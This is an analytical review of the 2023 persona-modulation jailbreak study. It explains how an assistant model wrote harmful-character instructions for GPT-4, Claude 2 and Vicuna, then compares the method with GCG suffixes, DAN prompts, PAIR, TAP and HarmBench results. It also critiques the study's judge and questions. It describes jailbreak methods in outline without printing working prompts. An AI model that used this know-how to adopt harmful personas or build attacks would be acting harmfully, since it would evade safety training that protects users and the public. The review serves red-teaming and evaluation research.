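# The persona-modulation jailbreak of Rusheb Shah and colleagues and its reception in jailbreak research

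## The original experiment and what it measured

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests. In the usual form of this safety training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give answers that its safety training should prevent.

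Jailbreaks differ in the access they require. A white-box attack requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, uses the weights to find a string of text to add to a request. A black-box attack requires only the ability to send text and read the reply, which anyone with an account has. ChatGPT users wrote the role-play prompts called DAN ("Do Anything Now") with only this access. Some attacks also transfer, meaning that an attack made with one model succeeds on another.

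Researchers usually have another language model, the judge, decide which of the thousands of answers count as harmful, and the choice of judge can determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into little-used languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing.

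In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) described a black-box jailbreak that steers a model into playing a character likely to comply with harmful requests. They measured the harmful completion rate, the share of answers that the judge labels harmful. Most benchmarks instead measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the specific harmful behaviour requested. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the 2023 results comes from this difference, because an answer can be harmful without being what was requested.

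### Authors and method

Rusheb Shah, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, Soroush Pour and Arush Tagade contributed equally to the paper. The other two authors are Stephen Casper of MIT and Javier Rando of ETH Zurich. The work began at ARENA, a six-week course in machine-learning engineering for people who want to work on AI alignment. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the May and June 2023 course, lists the work among the students' final projects and names Feuillade-Montixi and Casper as the project's mentors. Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues presented a poster on it at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS 2023. The poster had an earlier title, *Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation*, and did not list Casper as an author.

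The technique was older than the project. In *Scalable And Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks For Language Models Via Persona Modulation*, a forum post that announced the paper, Pour, rusheb and colleagues (2023) credit Feuillade-Montixi with the prompt-engineering methods behind the technique and describe their own contribution as automating and scaling them.

Persona prompts were slow to write by hand. Models such as GPT-4 generally declined to take on a harmful character, so an attacker had to find working instructions by trial and error. Shah and colleagues automated this work with an assistant model. Given a harmful topic, the assistant generated characters who would plausibly go along with it and wrote the instructions for playing them. GPT-4 was both the assistant and the main target. In early trials the weaker GPT-3.5 mostly failed as an assistant, so Shah and colleagues suggested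 that better models might write better attacks. They withheld their prompts, described the method only in outline, and told the developers of the target models before publishing.

Shah and colleagues manually listed 43 categories of content that providers' policies forbid, from academic cheating to genocide. For each category, the assistant model wrote one question, five personas to answer it, and three sets of instructions per persona. The target model answered three times under each set, giving 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. As a baseline, each model also answered each question 20 times without a persona. The researchers counted every answer rather than picking the best of several tries, and judged only the model's first reply. Producing the 45 persona answers for one category cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes.

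The other two targets were Claude 2, from Anthropic, and Vicuna-33B, a model with openly available weights. Both received the instructions GPT-4 had written, so their results measure how well the attack transfers between models.

### Results

The persona instructions sharply raised the harmful completion rate in all three models. Shah and colleagues published the percentages, and the counts in brackets come from multiplying those percentages by the sample sizes.

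| Model | Harmful without a persona (of 860 answers) | Harmful with a persona (of 1,935 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% (2) | 42.48% (822) |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% (12) | 61.03% (1,181) |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% (2) | 35.92% (695) |

One sentence in the paper's results section swaps the figures for Claude and Vicuna by mistake, giving Claude 35.92% and Vicuna 61.03%. The abstract and tables agree on the values above, and the same paragraph later calls Vicuna the least vulnerable of the three models.

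Results varied widely by category. Across the three models, the judge flagged 96.30% of answers in the category of promoting xenophobia and none for cannibalism. Disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%) were near the top, while illegal hacking (22.96%), computer malware (10.37%) and theft (2.96%) were near the bottom. Categories in which the harm lies in an opinion generally scored higher than those in which it lies in practical help, but insider trading (71.11%) and tax evasion (67.41%) were exceptions.

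The rates also differed between models within a category. For support of terrorist activities, the rate was 73.33% for Claude 2 and 8.89% for both GPT-4 and Vicuna. For ableism, it was 100% for GPT-4 and a third of that for Vicuna. With only one question per category, it is impossible to tell how much of this variation comes from the topic and how much from the question's wording. Each model's 1,935 answers came from just 43 questions, and a different set might have given a noticeably different average.

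### The judge's errors

GPT-4 was the judge as well as the assistant and the main target. As judge, it used PICT, a template that Feuillade-Montixi had devised. The template contained an answer and the name of a category, and GPT-4 had to decide whether the answer contained harmful content related to that category. The template did not include the question that the target model had been answering.

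To check the judge, Shah and colleagues labelled 300 randomly chosen answers themselves and found 120 harmful and 180 harmless. Against those labels, the judge had a precision of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the answers it flagged were harmful, and a recall of 0.66, meaning that it caught about two thirds of the harmful ones. Because the judge missed about 41 harmful answers and wrongly flagged only about 8 harmless ones, they describe their rates of harmful answers as a lower bound.

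Shah and colleagues do not estimate how much higher the true rate might be, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The judge flagged about 87 answers in a sample where they found 120 harmful ones. Scaling GPT-4's rate by the same proportion gives 0.4248 × 0.91 / 0.66, or about 59%.

That figure is only rough, for several reasons. One is sampling error: with 120 harmful answers in the check, the recall could easily be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.75, which alone moves the result between about 52% and 67%. A deeper problem is that precision depends on the mix of answers. A judge with fixed habits will have a high precision where most answers are harmful and a low one where few are, and the 300 answers mixed three models, with and without personas. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that avoids this by using only the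 judge's error rates on truly harmful and truly harmless answers:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless answers that the judge correctly labels harmless, here about 172 of 180, or 0.96. For GPT-4 with personas, the formula gives about 62%, close to the simpler estimate. For GPT-4 without personas, it gives about −7%, which is impossible.

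The formula gives an impossible result because it assumes that the judge errs equally often on all answers. In the mixed sample the judge wrongly flagged some 4% of harmless answers, yet it flagged only 0.23% of all GPT-4's baseline answers. Nearly all of its false alarms must therefore have come from persona answers, perhaps because a harmless reply in an unpleasant voice looks harmful. Uneven errors of this kind can mislead badly when a comparison is close. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives a worked example in which a judge that is three percentage points less sensitive to one group's outputs turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent small loss. Such errors would not erase a gap of 42 points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

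The finding that Claude 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models deserves less confidence than the finding that all three were vulnerable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a single check of the judge, pooled over several models, "requires justification; it cannot be a default design choice." In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point to an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that error with other models. It is unknown whether the judge made a similar error with Claude 2 in 2023, because Shah and colleagues did not report its accuracy for each model. Claude 2 also received its persona instructions in a user message because, unlike GPT-4 and Vicuna, it had no separate slot for system instructions.

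False alarms also weaken the claim that the jailbreak works across many categories. Shah and colleagues report harmful answers from all three models in 36 of the 43 categories, and from at least one model in 42. A model counted towards these totals if the judge flagged even one of its 45 answers in a category. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers, a model that gave no harmful answers in a category would still have a more than 80% chance of being flagged at least once. The real error rate must have varied by topic, since the judge flagged none of the 135 answers about cannibalism. Still, three of the 36 categories (genocide, body shaming and invasion of privacy) depend on a single flagged answer from one of the models.

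Evidence from outside the project suggests that the judge, PICT, was too lenient. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared several judges, including PICT, with human ratings of 1,361 answers to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, PICT scored answers 0.232 higher than people did on average. The two checks can both be right, because the human raters judged different things. Shah and colleagues labelled whether harmful content was present, while Souly and colleagues assessed how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim, and many answers contain nasty content that is of no practical use. "Lower bound" is a fair description of the 2023 rates if harm means offensive or policy-breaking text, but the rates may well be too high if it means useful assistance.

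### Two answers behind "185 times"

According to the abstract, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 185 times more often with personas. Without them, 0.23% of its answers were harmful, which works out to two of 860 (20 answers to each of 43 questions).

If the judge had flagged one baseline answer instead of two, the headline multiple would have been about 365; with three, it would have been about 122. A standard 95% interval for two events in 860 runs from roughly 0.03% to 0.84%, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 50 to 1,500. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it treats 20 answers to the same question as independent. The multiple also doesn't rank the models by how many harmful answers they gave under personas. Claude 2 gave the most, but its multiple is only about 44 because the judge flagged twelve of its baseline answers.

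None of this casts doubt on the low baseline. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models bare questions from a dataset they attribute to Shah and colleagues, and found rates of 0.5% to 4.5%. But the difference in percentage points, 42 for GPT-4, is a much steadier description of the result than the ratio.

### Innocuous questions

The questions are the more serious limitation. Shah and colleagues define them as questions that the model would decline by default, but most of their printed examples are ones any model should answer. The question for disinformation was how someone might spread their perspective widely. The models also had to describe the roles of men and women in society for sexism, explain the differences between religions for religious intolerance, and describe a person interacting with an animal for animal abuse.

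A model with no persona can answer such questions harmlessly, and the judge, which checks only for harmful content, will find none. The near-zero baseline is therefore poor evidence that the models were refusing. For many of the 43 categories, the experiment measured a change in the slant of answers to the same mild question, from balanced with the default model to bigoted or manipulative with the persona.

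Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the questions "do not always capture the intended harmful behaviour". For the genocide category, for example, the assistant produced a question about population control methods. They attribute this to GPT-4's safeguards, which they say kept it from writing very explicit questions. They also concede that the judge did not account for whether the information in an answer was hard to find with a search engine, but they do not discuss what these limitations imply for the baseline.

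Test questions written by language models often have this defect. Souly and colleagues found that such sets tend to include requests that are vague, unanswerable or not really forbidden. In other studies, this defect has usually raised the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark that counted ordinary questions about dating apps as violations; models complied with 31% to 52% of its prompts without any jailbreak. Shah and colleagues' judge classified answers by harmful content instead of compliance, so mild questions helped keep their baseline close to zero.

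The personas did overcome some reluctance. Shah and colleagues report that getting a model to play a harmful character was the hard part of the attack, and the assistant's instructions evidently managed it at scale. For xenophobia or disinformation, the slanted text is itself the harm, since a propagandist needs little else from a model. But the experiment lacked the comparisons needed to show how much reluctance the personas overcame. A plain one-line request to play the same character would have shown how much the elaborate instructions added. Explicit questions, asked with and without personas, would have shown how often a persona turned a refusal into help. Without these comparisons, the 42.48% figure cannot serve as an estimate of how often the method would get GPT-4 to help with something it had refused to do.

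The abstract mentions detailed instructions for making drugs and explosives just before it gives the rate, which can suggest that the rate covers them. Those instructions came from a semi-automated variant, in which a person adjusts the assistant's output at each stage and then converses with the target model. Shah and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 25 times less time than writing the attack by hand, and they say it can draw harmful answers to almost all of their questions. They support that claim with selected examples and report no systematic success rate for this variant.

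## Comparison with gradient-based attacks and hand-written role-play prompts

The gradient-based attack GCG and the hand-written DAN prompts were already well known when Shah and colleagues published their results in November 2023. Shah and colleagues ran neither, but they compared their result on Claude 2 with the published figure for GCG and suggested that their attack might be more powerful.

### How GCG works

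A model that opens its answer by agreeing to a request tends to go on and comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the GCG algorithm on this tendency in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a suffix, a short string placed after the request, that makes an agreeing opening as likely as possible. Trying every string is infeasible, so it uses gradients to estimate which changes to the suffix would raise that likelihood. It tests the promising changes, keeps the best and repeats this hundreds of times.

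Computing a model's gradients requires its weights, so Zou and colleagues could not run their search on GPT-4 or Claude. They ran it on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families and sent the finished suffixes to the commercial models. They optimised each suffix on 25 harmful requests at once so that it would work on others too. A suffix made this way for Vicuna-7B succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests to the same model.

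The search is slow. A single attack on a model the size of Vicuna-7B takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, according to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). If a suffix works on many requests, anyone can copy it and reuse it without repeating the search.

### DAN and its patching

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of these accounts had shared only one prompt, and the researchers concluded that most of the writers were amateurs. However, 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days.

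The first DAN prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. The prompt cast ChatGPT as a character exempt from the rules. Later families of prompts added other tactics and often grew longer. Most of the prompts resembled ordinary requests for games and stories, so a filter based on meaning has trouble distinguishing them from those requests.

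Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest families on 390 questions. Against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts had an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 41.0% for the questions alone. The rate without jailbreak prompts was high because the set included topics such as lobbying and financial advice, where the model mostly answered without them. For questions about illegal activity, the prompts raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

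The June version was about as vulnerable, at 67.1%, but in the November version the average fell to 10.3%. The rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt hardly changed, so the model had not become stricter in general. It now refused even simple arithmetic when the question was placed in one of the old prompts, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against those prompts. Rewording the prompts brought the average back up to between 27% and 39%, depending on the technique. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because of such patches. Shah and colleagues counted 11 versions of DAN when they wrote their paper.

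### The three approaches side by side

Persona modulation shares its plain language with DAN and its automation with GCG.

| | GCG | DAN-style prompts | Persona modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of at least one open model; text access to the final target | Text access to the target | Text access to the target and to a capable assistant model |
| Writer of the text | A search algorithm | ChatGPT users | A language model, working from one hand-written prompt |
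| Ordinary language? | Mostly not, apart from stray readable phrases | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | About 20 minutes of processor time per attack on a small model; copying is free | Volunteers' time; copying is free | Under $3 and ten minutes for 45 answers on one topic |
| Transfer in 2023 | High to GPT-3.5, lower to GPT-4, almost none to Claude 2 | Average success of 56% to 68% on PaLM 2, ChatGLM and Vicuna | Harmful answers from Claude 2 and Vicuna |
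| Length of exchange | One request and one answer | The character can persist | The character can persist |

Shah and colleagues estimate that a successful persona attack takes one to four hours by hand, 10 to 30 minutes with an AI assistant and some human editing, and seconds when fully automated. Using new wording for each topic should also make the attack harder to block than a DAN prompt that thousands of people have copied, although their experiment did not test this.

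Shah and colleagues present the longer conversation as an advantage over GCG because, once a model has taken on the persona, the attacker can work with it on a task that needs several steps. DAN prompts also ask the model to stay in character, so this does not set persona modulation apart from older role-play prompts. Their evidence for the advantage is limited to selected examples.

### Was Claude 2 weak, or GCG?

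Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They doubted that the gap showed much about Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, so a suffix that worked on Vicuna was more likely to work on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. They also suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model.

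Persona modulation drew harmful answers from Claude 2 61% of the time, more than from either of the other models. Shah and colleagues concluded that Claude 2 was not especially robust and that their attack might be stronger than GCG. They thought its strength might come from being able to target GPT-4 directly. That is an odd explanation for success on Claude 2, particularly because their GPT-4 assistant wrote the instructions without querying the target model. GPT-4's writing skill seems a more likely reason.

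The two percentages measure different things. Zou and colleagues tested models with explicit instructions to do something harmful. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of them and Claude 2 with none. The questions in the persona experiment were mostly ones that any model would answer, and the judge checked the replies for harmful content.

The success criteria differed just as much. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows their scoring, applies this criterion by counting any answer that contains none of 29 listed phrases as a success. Under that rule, many of the harmless baseline answers in the persona experiment would have counted as successful attacks, since a balanced answer to a mild question contains no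 refusal. A hateful answer containing the word "illegal" would have counted as a failure.

The counting method also differed, this time in GCG's favour. GCG's 46.9% is the share of requests on which at least one of four suffixes worked. Individually, the suffixes reached between 24% and 35% on GPT-4. Shah and colleagues averaged over every answer. If they had counted each category in which GPT-4 gave at least one flagged answer, their GPT-4 rate would have been 86% (37 of 43), about twice the one they reported. That count would not be a fair comparison either, because it would allow 45 tries per category against GCG's four suffixes.

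Comparing models within each study avoids some of these problems. In those comparisons, GPT-4 was far more vulnerable than Claude 2 to GCG but less vulnerable to personas. A model can firmly refuse explicit requests and still play a bigot when the question is mild, so this reversal doesn't mean that Claude 2 was weak in general. The persona result shows that Claude 2 would readily produce offensive text in character, which is a real weakness, but it doesn't show how Claude 2 would have answered the GCG study's requests under a persona.

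### HarmBench and the missing figure

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to allow such comparisons, and published it in February 2024 with results for 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. The benchmark tests whether each attack can elicit the same set of behaviours, and uses the same classifier to measure success.

HarmBench showed that researchers needed common rules for evaluating attacks. With phrase-matching, changing the maximum length of a model's answers could shift success rates by up to 30%. On the benchmark's standard behaviours, which are plain requests with no accompanying document or image, phrase-matching agreed with human labels 71% of the time. The judge from the DAN study agreed 66% of the time, a GPT-4 judge from another paper 90%, and HarmBench's own classifier 95%. HarmBench also found only 58 distinct behaviours among the 500 requests in GCG's original test.

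Attack success rates remain difficult to compare even with standard benchmarks. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack success rate describes one test session and may not be reproducible, and that it can mislead when used alone to compare different applications.

HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, mentions persona modulation only in its survey of earlier work. They list the 2023 paper as comparing its method with no others. Its set of 43 categories is one of two, among nine earlier test sets, that they mark as lacking specific behaviours. They left the method out of their experiments because its pipeline was "not directly transferable" to the benchmark's behaviours.

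The benchmark gives these success rates, in per cent, for the rival attacks on standard behaviours. PAIR and TAP are automated attacks that use a language model to repeatedly rewrite a request in plain language in response to the target's replies; TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once. The human-written prompts come from Shen and colleagues' collection.

| Model | Direct request | Human-written jailbreaks | Transferred GCG | PAIR | TAP |
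|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Shah and colleagues attacked GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version. Transferred GCG scored 14.0% on that version, only four percentage points above a direct request and far below the 46.9% reported in the original GCG study. That study used the March version of GPT-4, different suffixes and requests, a looser judge and the any-of-four rule. Since the same attack's score can vary this much between papers, a similar gap between two attacks tested in different papers is weak evidence that either is stronger.

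On GPT-4, the human-written jailbreaks succeeded less often than direct requests, perhaps because OpenAI had blocked familiar jailbreak wording without making its models refuse harmful requests more often. The results for GPT-3.5 fit this suspicion, since between the June and November 2023 versions the success rate of these jailbreaks fell from 25.9% to 2.7%, while that of direct requests rose from 16.5% to 35.0%.

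Claude 2's figures count against the claim that it was not especially robust, at least for explicit requests. Vicuna's training data might explain why GCG transferred poorly, but PAIR and TAP, which adapt to the target's replies, also succeeded only 2.0% of the time. However, Mazeika and colleagues say that Anthropic's API applied filters they could not switch off, so the low rates may partly reflect the filters rather than the model. Zou and colleagues had believed in 2023 that the filter covered only the chat interface. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the commercial models that some attacks relied on with an open one, Mixtral 8x7B, and they acknowledge that this can make those attacks less effective.

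No persona-modulation figure can go in this table. The benchmark counts an answer only if the model carried out a specific behaviour or clearly tried to, and it excludes other harmful answers. Shah and colleagues counted any harmful content related to a broad category. Some of their flagged answers would presumably pass the stricter test, but the published rates do not show how many. A comparable figure would require adapting the pipeline to the benchmark's behaviours, running it on the same model versions and scoring the answers with the benchmark's classifier.

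### Training against one kind of attack

The benchmark also shows why a model's record against GCG is a poor guide to how it would fare against personas. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 specifically to resist GCG. During training, they kept running GCG against the model as it changed, lowered the probability of the agreeing openings that GCG was seeking, and raised the probability of a refusal. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. The success rates on standard behaviours, again in per cent, were:

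| Model | Direct request | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| R2D2 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 76.5 |

The R2D2 training stopped GCG completely on these behaviours. It also worked against the human-written jailbreaks, which are fixed templates in ordinary language, but barely affected TAP, which uses another model to rework each request. The training's success therefore did not depend simply on whether an attack was gibberish or plain English. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that general protection may require training against several different kinds of attack.

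Persona modulation uses role-play, as many of the human-written templates do, and a model tailors it to the topic, as with PAIR and TAP. The R2D2 results therefore don't clearly predict how well it would work on R2D2. They do show that a model can have a 0.0% attack success rate under one attack and fail almost completely under another. Two months later, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported a 100% success rate on R2D2 with an attack they adapted to each model.

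GCG has since become much less effective against defended models. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, describe its suffixes as incoherent text that existing defences easily detect. Newer attacks that use the same kind of search have done better. Against Circuit Breaker, a defence from 2024, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports a success rate of 2.5% for GCG with full access to the weights and 25% for a method that also suppresses the model's tendency to refuse. The newer method's suffixes transferred to GPT-4o, a commercial model also from 2024, with a success rate of 76%.

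## How researchers and the press took up the work

Shah and colleagues withheld their prompts, so nobody could rerun the attack from the paper alone. Other researchers could still use the paper's list of topics, outline of the method and name for the technique. Several of those who did so described the original experiment incorrectly.

### Citations in benchmarks

Some papers cite Shah and colleagues only in a list, as HarmBench does in its review of earlier work. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, cites their paper in three places and makes more use of it.

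One of the three is a list of attacks that rely on a second language model. It credits Shah and colleagues, along with two other groups, with using such a model to rephrase harmful requests. This is not quite accurate, because in the persona experiment the question stayed the same with and without the attack, and only the instructions around it changed.

Chao and colleagues also list the paper among studies that used a language model as the judge. They compared six judges on 300 examples that people had labelled. They did not test the PICT template, but GPT-4 with a different template missed 9.1% of the harmful answers. In Shah and colleagues' own check, GPT-4 with PICT had missed about a third. The two checks used different answers and different definitions of harm, so this is only weak evidence that the template caused the higher miss rate.

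The remaining citation is in JailbreakBench, which contains 100 harmful requests. Chao and colleagues write that the 2023 paper's topics partly inspired many of their own. They wrote 55% of the requests themselves and took the rest from older datasets, but used none of the 2023 paper's questions. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too readily. Many of the mild questions in the persona experiment would fit better among the harmless requests.

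Chao and colleagues disagree with the decision to withhold prompts. They list it among the practices that make jailbreak research hard to reproduce, and argue that developers can use published prompts to train models to resist attacks. Their collection initially contained prompts from four sources, and persona modulation was not among them.

The clearest reuse of data came in 2026, when Lu and colleagues tested newer models with a set of persona jailbreaks they attribute to Shah and colleagues.

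### Credit for model-written attacks

Researchers had used one language model to attack another before the persona paper, and Shah and colleagues cite four earlier examples. Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* in February 2022. Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the persona paper, led a similar project that came out in June 2023. PAIR appeared in October 2023, less than a month before the persona paper. PAIR's first author, Patrick Chao, later led JailbreakBench.

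Shah and colleagues added the characters. Their assistant model generated them without access to the target's replies, whereas PAIR depends on those replies.

Later descriptions blur this difference. The 2024 survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* puts the paper in a category called "LLM-based Generation". That category depends on who writes the prompt rather than what it contains, so DeepInception, another method built on role-play, appears under a separate heading for attacks that wrap a request in a fictional scenario.

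*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* discusses the persona paper in a paragraph about researchers who train a model to be an attacker. Two of the other methods in that paragraph, MasterKey and PAP, did involve such training, but Shah and colleagues trained nothing and gave GPT-4 a hand-written prompt. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses* also describes the attacker model as searching for a persona that the target is susceptible to. That suggests trial and error against the target, which is how PAIR works.

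Neither the survey nor JailbreakBench mentions Perez and colleagues in the passage that introduces the persona paper. JailbreakBench credits PAIR and TAP with using a model to generate jailbreaks, but someone who read only these passages could easily think the idea dated from 2023. Perez and colleagues have the better claim to the general idea, while the persona paper showed more narrowly that a model could write role-play jailbreaks cheaply, on many topics, without adjusting them to the target.

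### Fewer refusals, but little more harm

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, name the paper as a forerunner and try to improve on it. They say Shah and colleagues combined "15 predefined persona prompts" with attack prompts, but GPT-4 wrote 15 sets of instructions for each of the 43 questions, or 645 in all, and the researchers had not defined them in advance. Zhang and colleagues are right that the earlier team did not refine its prompts or analyse them in depth.

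Their own automated search produces many persona descriptions and keeps those that lead to the fewest refusals. They report that the resulting personas cut refusals by 50–70% across several models and raised the success of other attacks by 10–20%.

The effect on refusals varied more than that range suggests. On 1,200 prompts from the TrustLLM benchmark, refusals fell by more than 80 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the two models that Zhang and colleagues had used for the search. With the same personas, refusals fell by 55 points on DeepSeek-V3 and about 50 on Qwen2.5-14B, but by only 19 on Llama-3.1-8B.

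A model that doesn't refuse a request may still give no useful help with it. The table shows GPT-4o's results, in per cent, on 520 explicit requests from AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues made for GCG. PAP is an attack that rewords a request to make it more persuasive.

| Input to GPT-4o | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 99.2 | 3.7 |
| Request with persona | 0.8 | 4.4 |
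| PAP | 57.7 | 54.6 |
| PAP with persona | 0.8 | 71.2 |

With only a persona added, GPT-4o almost never refused, but it gave hardly any more harmful content than before. Zhang and colleagues found that models given only a persona tend to deflect the request. The persona alone had somewhat more effect on the TrustLLM prompts, where it raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 25.7% to 33.5%. Personas usually made other attacks more effective too, although one combination did slightly worse on GPT-4o than the same attack without a persona.

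Zhang and colleagues selected their personas only for reducing refusals and kept them unconnected to any harmful topic, while Shah and colleagues' assistant in 2023 fitted each character to its question. This difference matters because an "aggressive propagandist" may well produce propaganda where a general-purpose character would deflect. Even so, the table gives a concrete reason not to treat a drop in refusals as a measure of harmful help, and its results come from the kind of explicit request that the 2023 experiment lacked.

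### A wider meaning for "persona modulation"

Shah and colleagues also applied the term "persona modulation" to earlier research in which people gave models a personality, including a study that got ChatGPT to produce toxic text by having it speak as famous people. They called the handmade version of their own attack "manual persona modulation" and the new one "automated". Some later writers use "persona modulation" only for handwritten role-play prompts, which the automation was meant to replace.

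In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) use the phrase "evil persona modulation jailbreaks" and give two examples. One is AIM, a well-known hand-written prompt about an amoral chatbot. The other is an instruction to begin the answer with a villainous phrase, and it barely involves a character. They do not cite the persona paper, so the shared phrase is no evidence that the paper influenced them.

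Ball and colleagues wanted to know whether different jailbreaks work in the same way inside a model. They ran 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four open models. For the types that worked, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at the end of each request. They then calculated a "jailbreak vector" for each type:

jailbreak vector = average of (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

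Next they took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a vector from the model's activations while it processed the prompt and wrote its answer. Most of the jailbreaks stopped working, even when the vector came from a different type of jailbreak. On average, fewer than 14% still succeeded whichever vector they used, and at most 4.3% did with the AIM vector. A random vector of the same size left between 57% and 71% working, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model. When they instead added the vectors while the model processed plain harmful requests, it often gave harmful answers.

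The results also held for GCG's suffixes. Persona prompts therefore seem to share part of their mechanism with very different attacks, at least in these small models.

Ball and colleagues also tested one possible form of that mechanism, in which jailbreaks make a request register as less harmful. They measured how closely each model's activations matched a pattern that separates harmful from harmless questions. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks weakened the match, but those that weakened it more were not consistently more successful. One persona prompt, "evil confidant", succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen 14B even though it weakened the match comparatively little. Weakening the match may contribute to a jailbreak's success, but it can't fully explain it.

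*Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a series of blog posts, widens the term further by using "Persona Modulation" as the heading for AIM, evil confidant and a third hand-written prompt, all of which Alexander Wei and colleagues had studied in 2023. It also cites Ball and colleagues as evidence that effective jailbreaks, especially persona modulation, change a model's perception of harm. The emphasis on persona modulation is wrong, because the two jailbreaks with the largest effect on perceived harm both hid the request among unrelated writing tasks.

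*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the plainer term "persona jailbreaks" and adds evidence that these prompts produce a distinctive pattern of activity inside a model. The researchers took 15,000 prompts from the dataset that Shen and colleagues had collected online and used a language model to pick out those that relied on a persona. One feature inside the model they studied responded most strongly to that group. In randomly chosen pairs, the feature was more active on a persona jailbreak than on an ordinary request 96% of the time, and more active on a persona jailbreak than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time.

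This is compatible with Ball and colleagues' result, since an attack can have both shared and distinctive components. Both studies used prompts that people had shared or researchers had already catalogued. Instructions that a model writes for one topic, as in Shah and colleagues' 2023 work, could be represented differently inside a model.

### Press and forum reactions

The main press report was Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, in December 2023. Like the paper's abstract, it mentioned advice on making drugs and bombs shortly before giving the rates, which do not cover that advice. It presented the rates as the share of attacks that succeeded. Its claim that AI makes the process 25 times as fast comes from the human-assisted variant, not the automated one that produced the rates.

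Rusheb Shah described the attacks more modestly than the headline did. He told Scientific American that they mainly got models to say things their developers didn't want them to say, and that the danger might grow as models became more powerful. His description captures what the judge measured better than a success rate does.

Neither Shah nor Soroush Pour expected a complete fix. Pour said that impersonating characters "is a very core thing that these models do". Shah called reducing the problem to zero "probably unrealistic" and thought the useful question was how close to zero developers could get.

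Mike Katell, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in the study, was more worried about the companies' commitment. He recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into making racist and sexist statements, as an early warning that such systems are hard to control. He said developers were working hard on safety, but at least a few would probably tire of the effort. OpenAI declined to comment to Scientific American, and Anthropic and the team behind Vicuna had not replied when the article appeared.

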